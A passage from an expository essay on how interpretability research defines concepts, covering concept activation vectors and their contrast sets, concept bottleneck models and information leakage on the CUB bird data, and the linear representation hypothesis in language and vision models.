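so the contrast examples contribute exactly as much to the vector as the positive examples do. Imagine a layer with three neurons that respond to stripes, to black-and-white colouring and to hide, in that order, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average for the zebra close-ups is (1, 1, 1). The vector then depends on what the researcher subtracts:

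| Contrast photographs | Their average activation | Resulting vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random objects | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| Leopards | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Red-striped deckchairs | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Pandas | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |

If zebra close-ups are contrasted with striped deckchairs, the vector labelled "striped" ignores stripes. If they are contrasted with random objects, the vector includes everything the close-ups have in common, so random objects are a less neutral choice than they seem. Only a contrast with pandas isolates stripes, and choosing pandas requires already knowing that the intended concept is stripes and not colouring or hide. Adding striped shirts and deckchairs to the positive examples would also help, but only to rule out the properties that the collector thought to vary.

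To compare textures, Kim and colleagues train the probe for stripes against dots and meshes instead of random photographs, and many of their published scores come from such relative vectors. A high score then means that the class is associated more with stripes than with the other textures. This differs from the claim that stripes matter, but both claims would normally be labelled "striped".

Schnoor and colleagues call the usual choice of contrast examples "rather arbitrary". They also show that a hostile analyst could alter the concept vector to push the scores for chosen classes towards 0 or 1. This attack is a worst case, so it doesn't show that honest choices distort results as badly.

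Correlations in the data cause the same problem even without an adversary. Yeh and colleagues describe a model whose output depends only on whether an animal is black or white. If 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black, the vector for "cat" lies close to the vector for "white", and TCAV may report that the model relies on "cat". *ICON decomposition*, a 2026 paper on auditing concepts, traces such errors to testing one concept at a time and points out that both probes and concept activation vectors have this weakness.

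Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how often ordinary probes pick up the wrong property. They trained a probe for "horse" on 50 photographs with horses and 50 without, then ran it on other photographs without horses until it had wrongly reported a horse in 50 of them. They then trained a second probe, using those 50 mistakes in place of the horse photographs. None of the photographs labelled "horse" in this second set contained a horse, so whatever the second probe learned was something that tends to go with horses or look like them.

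Across 148 concepts, the standard probes were right 81% of the time on new photographs, and the probes trained on mistakes were right 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, on a scale where 1 means that vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which are different objects found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44. A probe can therefore achieve most of a standard probe's above-chance accuracy without any example of the concept, so a standard probe's accuracy is weak evidence of which concept it found.

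### One network, two probe datasets

If a concept is partly defined by its examples, explanations should change when the examples do. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, using a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained the same network once with labelled photographs from the ADE20k dataset and once with labelled photographs from the Pascal dataset.

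One method finds the labelled concepts that best predict the network's output. With ADE20k, the top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. For "corn field", the concept "dog" was important with Pascal but not with ADE20k. A second method labels each neuron with the concept it responds to most, and 60 of 123 neurons received very different labels with the two collections. One of them was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

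Ramaswamy and colleagues also computed two concept activation vectors for each of 32 concepts, one from the Pascal photographs and one from ADE20k. Each vector detected its concept reasonably well within its own collection, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was only about 0.08, and for "rock" it was slightly below zero. They suspect that this is because the collections differ in what they contain. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of those from ADE20k.

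Some of this disagreement is more damaging than the rest. If a collection has no label for ice rinks, explanations based on it cannot mention them, which is a gap in the vocabulary rather than a contradiction. The low similarity may also overstate the problem, because in a layer with hundreds of neurons, quite different vectors can sort the same photographs correctly. Such vectors also vary between layers and between runs. The dog in the corn field is a more serious problem, because a user who saw only the Pascal explanation would believe something about the network that the ADE20k explanation does not support.

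In the same study, Ramaswamy and colleagues used the activations of a standard image classifier to train simple classifiers for the concepts in the probe datasets, and found the concepts much harder to learn than the scene classes. Median precision, adjusted for how common each concept or scene is, was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. All five of the concepts that best explained "bathroom", including "toilet" and "shower", were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. A network is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by first recognising showers if showers are harder to learn, so Ramaswamy and colleagues want explanations to use only concepts that are easy to learn.

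### What better examples can fix

Defenders of examples can reply that these objections apply only to careless collections. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a carefully built collection of texts for four concepts (ambition, investigation, democracy and envy). For each concept, a language model wrote pairs of short texts modelled on passages from old books. Both texts in a pair follow the same sentence structure, but only one expresses the concept. In one pair for ambition, a man announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, and a woman posts that she needs the followers to see something. The labels were checked with a second prompt, and only pairs with opposite labels were kept. The ambition set has 11,854 texts.

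Linear probes trained on these sets did well above chance on new texts in every layer tested except the first, where the activation reflects only the final token. Abdelwahab and colleagues also propose controls that scramble the labels or the inputs, to make sure that a probe isn't simply learning the task by itself. But these controls can't show whether a probe detects ambition or something that often accompanies it. For example, the man with the million followers mentions a number and a deadline, while the woman mentions neither. If that difference is common in the set, a probe for "states a target" would do nearly as well as one for ambition.

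Abdelwahab and colleagues first wrote a definition of each concept, which they gave to the language model and to the people who checked its labels. The definition determined which examples went into the set. This is probably the right way to build a probe dataset, but it loses the original advantage of using examples, which was that nobody needed a definition.

Researchers can get similar control over images by generating them. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) introduces Elements, a synthetic dataset from which researchers can build custom probe datasets to study a particular property. This works well for shapes and colours, but it is less clear how to do the same for a concept like "dangerous".

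Kim and colleagues' own safeguard is the repeated fitting mentioned earlier, typically 500 runs with different random contrast examples. A concept passes this significance test only if its average score differs reliably from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. Repetition is useful because scores can vary between runs. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) warn in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that a user may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

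Using more contrast photographs in a single run doesn't always fix this. Wenkmann and Garreau show that the variance of the vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of contrast photographs, but that the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling. This happens because step 5 counts each image as either "rises" or "falls", and for some images the derivative is so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector flips the result. *α-TCAV* (2026) also attributes the problem to this all-or-nothing count. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting a fixed stock of photographs over several runs and averaging the scores, which reduces the variance in inverse proportion to the number of runs.

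Significance tests protect against noise in the contrast set, but they don't address the main objection, which the zebra close-ups illustrate. The positive examples stay the same in all 500 runs, so a vector that mixes stripes with hide will mix them every time and easily pass the test.

Using several probe datasets works better, because a correlation that comes from how one dataset was collected is unlikely to appear in all of them. If the concept "dog" seems to matter for predicting "corn field" only when Pascal is the probe dataset, the analyst can discount that result. Ramaswamy and colleagues instead recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. This makes the explanation relevant to the kind of inputs the network was trained on, but it also preserves the training data's correlations. If nearly every horse in the training data stood in a field, a matching probe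 dataset will hardly help the analyst separate the concept "horse" from the concept "field".

The definition also causes a problem when datasets are compared. If a concept is literally a set of examples, the chairs in ADE20k and the chairs in Pascal are two concepts, and explanations based on them can't disagree. Most people who ask about chairs would treat both sets as samples of the same thing, and for that they need some idea of what is being sampled. Someone could instead accept that there are two concepts and report only that a network is sensitive to whatever distinguishes one set of photographs from another.

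## Concepts as attributes named by people

On the view that concepts are attributes named by people, the people who will use an explanation choose its vocabulary before anyone trains the model or looks inside it. For example, they could define "chair" before collecting any examples, which would settle what the collection is a sample of.

The best argument for this view is that an explanation should help people judge a model's output and correct its mistakes. A radiologist who grades knee X-rays for arthritis already thinks in terms of bone spurs and narrowed joint space, and the profession uses these attributes to define the grades. If a model grades knees by some other pattern, even a perfect description of that pattern won't help the radiologist do either. So experts should choose the vocabulary that the model learns.

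In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) also tried the alternative of looking for human-named attributes in an already trained network. Linear probes on a standard bird classifier got about 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3% for networks trained to predict those attributes. If developers know which concepts practitioners use, it seems wasteful to hope that a network will learn them by itself.

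### Building the attributes into the model

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named attributes and then predicts its output from them. In the earlier notation, f(x) = g(h(x)), the layer at the cut has one neuron per attribute, and training pushes each neuron towards its attribute's label. The rest of the network, g, receives only the resulting attribute scores. A user can read these scores and overwrite them, for instance when the model has mistaken a flaw in the image for a bone spur. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on knee X-rays, replacing two of the ten scores with the correct values cut the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

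They compared three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent training fits h to the attribute labels and g to the true attributes.
- Sequential training fits h first, then fits g to the scores that h produces.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising L(task) + λ · L(attributes), where λ sets how much the attributes count.

The joint model misidentified bird species 19.9% of the time, compared with about 24% for the other two models and 17.5% for a standard network. Koh and colleagues remark that joint training lets the model change the concepts to improve its performance on the task. This turned out to be a serious problem for defining concepts as attributes named by people.

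### From 312 bird attributes to 112

The birds come from a dataset known as CUB, which is still the standard test for these models. Wah, Branson and colleagues describe its 11,788 photographs of 200 species in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They took their vocabulary from a bird identification website, where people who knew birds had chosen the words. They split its 28 groups, such as belly colour, into 312 yes-or-no attributes, including one for each of 15 belly colours. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then marked the attributes in each photograph and how sure they were. These workers may not have known birds, and Wah and colleagues warned that such labels contain more error and subjectivity than species names.

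Only one worker labelled each photograph, and the results were noisy. Koh and colleagues cleaned them in two steps:

1. If more than half of a species' photographs have an attribute, give it to every photograph of that species. Otherwise give it to none.
2. Keep an attribute only if at least ten species have it after the vote.

This left 112 attributes. The second step removes attributes with too few positive examples to learn from, but an attribute that only three species share may be what a birdwatcher looks for.

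The vote discards differences within a species. Female red-winged blackbirds, for example, are streaky brown. If 35 of 60 photographs show males, the vote labels the plumage of all 25 females black. It also labels a bird's legs black when the photograph doesn't show them. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), a study of how people correct these models, notes that voting improves performance but could harm fairness. In medical data, for instance, voting could assign a minority of patients attributes they don't have.

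Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the species-level labels produced by the vote agree with the original worker's judgement on about 82% of image-attribute pairs. Agreement rises only to about 84% for the judgements that workers were most certain of, so workers' uncertainty isn't the main cause of the disagreement. Workers also made mistakes, such as describing a body and tail when the photograph showed only a head.

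### What the list takes for granted

A yes-or-no label assumes that an attribute is either present or absent. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of over 100 works on bottleneck models, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) point out that a score of zero can mean weak evidence, evidence of absence, or no information. A zero for "red wings" could mean that the wings are blurred, plainly black, or hidden behind a branch. A user who sets the score to zero cannot specify which of these they mean.

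Using these labels also assumes that competent people would agree on them. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who never made a mistake, and they call their results on birds optimistic for this reason. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, allowed the person making corrections to be unsure, and found that corrections then helped much less. Training on uncertain labels recovered some of the benefit, but too much uncertainty in training did harm.

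A more demanding assumption is that the list is complete. Once the attributes are known, the photograph should contain nothing further that helps to identify the species:

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

Here I is mutual information, how much one quantity tells us about another, Y is the species, X the photograph and C the attributes. Saralajew and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on only the original attribute labels for each photograph. The best one named the right species 37.5% of the time. Random guessing would give 0.5%, so the attributes are informative, but published bottleneck models exceed 70%. The labels are noisy, and a network may detect differences of degree that yes-or-no labels can't record, so 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit. Even so, the attributes alone seem unlikely to explain the bottleneck models' higher accuracy.

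Developers can add attributes to the list, and many now ask a language model for suggestions. However, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that lists are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every attribute a task will need.

### Attributes that stand in relations

The attribute loss scores each attribute separately, so it does not prevent a model from predicting that a wing is both entirely black and entirely white. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists this independence assumption among the main weaknesses of bottleneck models.

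On the stricter view from knowledge representation, a rule linking the two predicates would be part of each concept:

AllBlackWing(x) → not AllWhiteWing(x)

Lee and colleagues use the term "ontological commitment" for the catalogue of concepts and relations that a system works with. The choice of catalogue affects which inferences are easy. A system that classes "dog" and "cat" as pets can more easily predict that people will be nearby than one that classes them under a zoological order. On this view, two models could detect dogs equally well and still have different concepts of a dog, much as the theory-theory says of people.

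Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, tested whether models capture relations between concepts. For each concept, they checked which other concepts had the nearest vectors in the model. In the simplest test, every handwritten digit had its own colour, so the nearest concept to "2" should have been the colour of the twos. Concept activation vectors always passed. Concept embedding models, which give each attribute a vector as well as a score, failed for 13% of concepts on average, with wide variation between runs. On CUB, the nearest concepts were unstable across training runs for both kinds of vector, and both kinds reflected the known relations less well than a plain record of which attributes occur together.

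The instability is a problem for anyone inferring relations between concepts from a model. But the relations in this study are mostly co-occurrence, which is weaker than what Lee and colleagues have in mind. Being a two doesn't imply being green, even if every two in the data is green, and a model that represented digit and color separately would arguably have better concepts.

Newer models have built-in relations between attributes. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) restricts the model to specified links between attributes and from attributes to outputs, and reports that this also reduces reliance on unintended information. Knab and colleagues describe other models that update related attributes when a user corrects one. But rules can't entirely replace labels. If the only constraint is "red wings and a black body make a blackbird", the unit named "red wings" could detect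 black bodies while the unit named "black body" detects red wings, and the rule would work just as well. Knab and colleagues call such cases reasoning shortcuts.

### How a score carries more than its name

The main objection to defining concepts this way is leakage. A unit that developers trained to report "has red wings" can carry other information, which the final classifier then uses. Suppose a model has only this one attribute and has to tell wrens from crows. Neither has red wings, but a wren's are rusty brown, so its score comes out a little higher:

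| Photograph | Red wings? | Score for "red wings" | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.21 | Wren |
| 2 | No | 0.17 | Wren |
| 3 | No | 0.04 | Crow |
| 4 | No | 0.02 | Crow |

All four scores are below 0.5, so the model gets the attribute right every time. The true attribute is the same for both species, so it can't help a classifier tell them apart. But a classifier that uses the scores and predicts "wren" above 0.1 is always right. If a user sees no red wings in photograph 1 and correctly changes the score to 0, the prediction changes from "wren", which is right, to "crow", which is wrong.

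Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that this happens in trained networks. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a network to score the remaining digits on "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the true answer was always no. A second network, given only the two scores, told odd digits from even ones 69% of the time, where chance was 50%. The first network was trained before the second, so nothing in its training rewarded learning about odd and even. Its scores still leaked this information because a probability depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between yes and no, and that distance is related to what the input looks like.

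Joint training makes the problem worse. In another of their experiments, the right answer was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated facts were true, but the bottleneck had units for only two of the facts. Someone who knew those two facts perfectly could reach an AUC of at most 0.875, where AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones (1 is perfect). The jointly trained model reached 0.999 because its two units also encoded information about the third fact.

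Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found much the same on the knee X-rays, using one attribute at a time. For one of the ten attributes, a predictor given the true value had a typical error of 0.80 grades, and an independently trained model had an error of 0.79. The joint model's error was 0.44, nearly as low as its 0.42 with all ten attributes. Very little of the joint model's accuracy can have come from the attribute the unit was named after.

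### Measuring leakage and living with it

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed scores for two kinds of leakage. One concerns the task and the other concerns information about one attribute in another attribute's score. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) writes the first as

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

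where c is the true attribute, ĉ the predicted score, y the output and H(y) the uncertainty about the output. In the wren example the attribute reveals nothing about the species and the score reveals everything, so CTL is 1. Real values are much lower. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports about 0.05 for an ordinary bottleneck model and 0.10 for a concept embedding model, from a single run of each. These are averages per attribute, and a small leak in each of 112 scores could still add up. An energy-based model scored close to zero, but only because it predicts the output from the image and not from its attributes. A low leakage score is therefore no guarantee that the attributes explain anything.

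One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1, which would make the wrens and crows indistinguishable again. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that rounding reduced accuracy to chance when the attributes were irrelevant by design. Rounding is less reliable with longer lists of attributes. Eight yes-or-no units have 256 possible patterns, enough to give each of 200 species its own code, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no units conveyed a surprising amount about the data.

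Espinosa Zarlenga thinks researchers shouldn't try to remove all leakage. With only 22 of the CUB attributes, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of birds. A model with 500 extra unlabelled units identified 73.3%, predicted the named attributes about as well, and still improved when a user corrected them. During training, this model was penalised for mistakes it made when given the true attributes. Its five largest weights for each species overlapped with the leak-free model's almost as much as those of two leak-free models overlapped with each other.

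This is a good defence of leaky models as tools. It gives less support to the claim that their predictions rest on named attributes, since most of the gain comes from units that nobody has named. But if the extra information stays in those units, the attribute labelled "red wings" can still mean red wings, and the explanation is only partial. Fewer people defend leakage between attributes. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts some task leakage but calls this kind always undesirable.

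### Right about the wings without looking at them

A correct attribute prediction doesn't prove that the model detected the attribute in the image, even if the score leaks nothing. CUB's cleaned labels are the same for every bird of a species, so a model could recognise a crow by its head, infer "black wings" from the species, and be marked correct. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a model could get all 112 attributes right this way if it classified every species correctly. A model that marked only visible attributes as present would match the labels about 82% of the time, whereas the standard models they trained reached about 95%.

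To check where the evidence came from, they also used a model that computes each score from a small patch of the photograph. With species-level labels, the model's strongest response fell near the right part for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes, and it mostly used the head to predict body, wing and tail attributes. With the original labels, the figures were 59% for head attributes and 46% for body attributes. In a concept embedding model, blurring the relevant part lowered the attribute's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19% of cases.

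Someone who defines concepts as named attributes can fairly reply that these are faults in the labels and the training. We can call a wing score that depends on the head a mistake only because people had already fixed what "wing" means. This reply preserves the definition, but it means that a unit with the right name and high accuracy doesn't establish that the model has the concept. A correct "red wings" shows that the photograph contained something that predicts the label, at least in photographs like those in the test. To conclude that the model detected red wings, researchers would have to show that the score falls when they cover the wings and stays the same when they cover the head. They can then test whether the species prediction depends on wing colour only by changing the score and checking that the prediction changes as it should for that colour.

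## Concepts as directions inside the network

In a concept bottleneck model, researchers can overwrite the score that represents wing colour. An ordinary network may instead represent wing colour as a direction in activation space, with no neuron reserved for it. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent many high-level concepts as directions. If so, a linear probe can read a concept from the activation, and researchers can change the concept by adding a vector to the activation.

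TCAV also computes a vector, but only to summarize a set of examples. On the view discussed here, the direction itself is the concept, and the examples are just one way of finding it.

### Why people expect directions

The idea goes back to early word vectors, in which the step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many later examples in language models, including directions for latitude, the sentiment of film reviews and political perspective. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model write about the bridge.

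A small network trained on records of the board game Othello represented the board linearly, but relative to the player whose turn it was. Linear probes for "my disc" and "your disc" were right 99% of the time, while probes for "black disc" and "white disc" were right only 62–75% of the time. The lower accuracy had looked like evidence against a linear representation.

The way layers connect also gives a reason to expect concepts to be directions. A neuron in the next layer typically starts by computing a weighted sum of the current layer's activations, so a direction is about the simplest form in which it could receive information. Lee, Canby and colleagues consider this explanation largely speculative.

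### A concept as something that can change alone

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the best-known formal version. It defines a concept as any factor of variation that can change in isolation, or more exactly, as a variable that depends on the text so far and influences the next word. "King" and "queen" form a counterfactual pair for the concept of gender because ideally they differ only in gender. This definition avoids the problem of the zebra close-ups, where stripes, colouring and hide all varied together.

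Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and language (English or French) are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian translation are not separable, because a word can't be in French and Russian at once.

Park and colleagues then distinguish three claims that people make when they call a concept linear:

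- **Subspace.** The differences between the members of counterfactual pairs all point the same way.
- **Measurement.** A linear probe can read the concept's value.
- **Intervention.** Adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves separable concepts alone.

To connect them, Park and colleagues use the last step of a language model. The model turns the text so far, x, into a context vector λ(x), and it has a fixed word vector γ(y) for every possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), so

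log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The right-hand side is a linear probe whose weights are the difference between the two word vectors. If this difference points in the same direction for every male–female pair, a probe along that direction measures gender for all of them. The subspace claim therefore implies the measurement claim, at least at this layer.

### An example in two dimensions

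Intervention is harder, because the vector that reads a concept is generally not the vector that changes it. Suppose the word vectors are king (0, 0), queen (1, 0), roi (1, 1) and reine (2, 1). The step from male to female is (1, 0) in both languages, and the step from English to French is (1, 1) for both genders. Let the context vector be (−1, −1), which makes "king" the most likely word. Adding different vectors to the context has these effects:

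| Vector added | New context vector | Log-odds of queen over king | Log-odds of roi over king |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, −1) | −1 | −2 |
| (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | (0, −2) | 0 | −2 |

Adding the gender direction, (1, 0), makes the model more likely to output "queen", but also more likely to output French. Adding (1, −1) changes only gender, because its dot product is positive with the gender step and zero with the language step.

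Park and colleagues get from one vector to the other by changing what counts as a right angle. A causal inner product is one under which separable concepts are always orthogonal. They estimate it from the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary:

⟨u, v⟩ = u · Mv, where M = Cov(γ)⁻¹

For the four words above, M has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying the gender step (1, 0) by M gives (4, −4), which points the same way as (1, −1), the vector that changes only gender. Multiplying the language step (1, 1) by M gives (0, 4), which changes only language. The causal inner product of the two steps is (1, 0) · (0, 4) = 0, although their ordinary inner product is 1.

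Training does not single out the ordinary inner product as the right one, because it depends only on the probabilities. These stay the same if someone stretches or shears all the word vectors and adjusts the context vectors to compensate. One such change moves the words to king (0, 0), queen (1, 0), roi (0, 1) and reine (1, 1). In the new coordinates, (1, 0) can be used both to read gender and to change only gender. The causal inner product thus unifies the three claims by selecting coordinates in which one vector can be used for all three purposes.

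The proof needs enough separable concepts to span the whole space, and many inner products would satisfy the definition. Using the covariance also requires assuming that the language of a word picked at random from the vocabulary reveals little about its gender.

### What happened in a real model

Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta, using 27 concepts such as male–female, singular–plural and English–French, with between 4 and 63 word pairs per concept. For each pair, they calculated the concept's direction from the remaining pairs and checked whether the pair's own difference lined up with it. For 26 concepts, the differences lined up much better than those of random word pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

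The directions also worked as probes. The French–Spanish direction, which came only from word pairs, separated passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias, while the male–female direction did not. To test interventions, Park and colleagues added increasing amounts of the gender vector to the model's representation of prompts such as "Long live the". "Queen" became the most likely next word, and "king" dropped out of the top five. Capitalisation hardly changed. With the prompt "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "woman" became the most likely word and "queen" came second, so the vector changed the gender of the answer but did not always produce the expected word.

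These are good results, but the right angles between separable concepts are weaker evidence than they seem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same orthogonality appears almost everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Even random vectors are nearly orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions, and rescaling by the covariance can strengthen the effect. This criticism doesn't apply to the probes or the interventions, which can be judged directly by whether they work.

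The theory also covers less than people often cite it for, because it requires concepts with two values and words that are single tokens. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) reports that for most models, single-token words make up less than 1% of a large multilingual dictionary. It extends the theory to multi-token words by representing each one as an ordered sequence of token vectors. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal".

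The proofs apply only to the last layer, but most experiments find that probes and interventions work best near the middle of the network, for example at layer 15 of 28. Lee, Canby and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

### A good probe without a common direction

Outside that last step, the three claims can come apart. Imagine an image network with a two-dimensional layer that represents red and blue shapes as follows:

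| | Circle | Square | Step from circle to square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Blue | (0, 5) | (1, 3) | (1, −2) |

A probe that classifies an activation as "square" whenever its first number exceeds 0.5 is always right. However, the step from circle to square for red shapes points in quite a different direction from the step for blue shapes, with a cosine similarity of −0.6. Adding the red step to a blue circle moves the activation to (1, 7). The probe classifies this as "square", but the blue squares are at (1, 3), and the rest of the network might treat (1, 7) as something other than a square.

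Even when a concept has a consistent direction, a probe's weights may not match it. Suppose stripes move the activation by (1, 1) and brightness moves it by (0, 1). The best probe for stripes has the weights (1, 0), because those weights cancel out brightness. But moving an activation by (1, 0) adds stripes and removes brightness. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) describes this mismatch in concept activation vectors, whose weights predict a concept's presence accurately but model its direction poorly. The paper proposes vectors that follow the concept's own signal and are unaffected by distractors such as brightness.

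### Do vision models know that three is three?

Pictures are a harder test of the subspace claim than words, because one concept can look very different across pictures. A handwritten 3, three raised fingers and three spheres have little in common as pixels. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested whether the change from two to three has the same direction for digits, fingers and spheres. They studied ten such changes, including clean to dirty and young to old, in 46 image networks.

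They call each kind of picture a regime. Within a regime, such as handwritten digits, they proceeded as follows:

1. Pair each picture of a two with a picture of a three, choosing the pairing that keeps the activations in each pair as close together as possible.
2. Average the differences for all pairs but one, and measure the cosine similarity between this average and the pair left out.
3. Repeat for every pair, and compare the result with the result for random pairs.

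To test whether a direction carries over, they took the average difference from one regime and compared it with the pairs in another. The table gives the share of tests in which the alignment was reliably above chance:

| Change | Within a regime | Between regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 100.0% | 94.6% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 100.0% | 46.9% |
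| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| All ten changes | 99.1% | 52.2% |

Almost every network has a direction for "one more" in handwritten digits and a direction for "one more" in fingers, but the two directions often differ. Sonthalia and colleagues call this fragmented linearity. Dogs and horses have more consistent directions than wetness does, presumably because their shapes stay recognisable in both photographs and sketches, while wet things have fewer visual features in common.

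The pairs are only approximate, since no two pictures differ in number alone. But poor pairing can't explain the whole result, because the same pairs gave clear directions within each regime. More importantly, alignment between regimes can be weak even when it is reliably above chance. In one network trained to match pictures with captions, the step from two to three carried over between all four regimes, but the average cosines were only 0.08 to 0.29 between regimes, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within them.

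For all ten changes, networks with clearer directions within regimes also tended to share them more between regimes. The more a network shared its directions, the better a direction from one regime sorted pictures from another. Better networks may therefore come closer to having a single direction for "three". If a supervised network's directions don't carry over, someone who equates concepts with directions has to say that the network has several concepts of three, or none.

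### A family of hypotheses

Researchers who disagree about the linear representation hypothesis may be discussing different claims. Lee, Canby and colleagues distinguish a strong version, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features this way. Counterexamples, such as the circle on which some language models place the days of the week, refute the strong version, but no counterexample can refute the weak one, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover that feature. Lee, Canby and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset, and whether the model merely contains the feature or also uses it.

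Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a claim must also specify when two representations count as the same. In the king and queen example, two sets of coordinates gave identical probabilities. If we treat them as two descriptions of one representation, we can't say that gender and language are at right angles in the representation itself, because that is true in only one set of coordinates.

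Mathematicians describe the permitted changes of coordinates as a group. The larger the group, the fewer properties survive every change in it:

| Claim about the representation | Changes of coordinates that preserve it |
|---|---|
| The differences between pairs are parallel | Any shift, rotation, stretch or shear that can be undone |
| Two concept directions are at right angles | Shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling |
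| An added vector has length 5 | Shifts, rotations and reflections |

On this view, the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same and in what kind of object they take a concept to be. If coordinates change by a matrix A, a difference v between activations becomes Av, while a probe's weights w must become A⁻ᵀw for the probe to give the same outputs. Researchers routinely compare the two or use one in place of the other because both are lists of numbers of the same length, but this is justified only given a choice of inner product, such as Park and colleagues'.

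Researchers can switch between these claims within a single study without noticing. Yao and colleagues' main example is a well-known experiment on why language models refuse harmful requests. The experimenters calculated one vector and used it in two ways. They added it to activations, where its length matters, and they removed everything along its direction, where its length is irrelevant. Both interventions worked, but Yao and colleagues object to presenting them together as evidence for one "refusal direction".

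One objection is that a developer has one particular trained model, so its angles and lengths are facts about something real. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that such facts belong to one set of parameters and the procedure that produced it, and that researchers would have to repeat the measurements across training runs before generalising. The objection seems good enough for someone monitoring a single deployed model. It is less helpful for defining a concept, because if concepts depended on these angles and lengths, two networks that compute exactly the same function could have different concepts.

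### One word, many directions

A concept's direction can also vary within one network, depending on where and how researchers look for it. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson and colleagues studied three ways this happens to concept activation vectors, partly using their synthetic images of coloured and textured shapes.

The direction for a concept differs between layers. Nicolson and colleagues added the vector for "striped" at one layer of an image classifier, let the network compute the next layer, and compared the result with what they got by adding the next layer's vector for "striped" there instead. The results didn't match, and no vector they could find at the next layer gave an exact match. They also proved that an exact match is possible only if the computation between the layers has a very special form.

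The explanation can depend on which layer is used. An explanation based on one late layer of the classifier indicated that stripes made "tiger" more likely, while those based on earlier layers indicated no sensitivity to stripes, even though probes at every layer detected stripes with over 96% accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues measured how common such conflicts are with a score that is 1 when all layers agree on the direction of a concept's influence and 0 when they split evenly. The average was 0.868 for the photo classifier and 0.841 for the synthetic images, so most explanations were fairly stable. But 14% of explanations for the photo classifier and 23% for the synthetic images scored 0.5 or less, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

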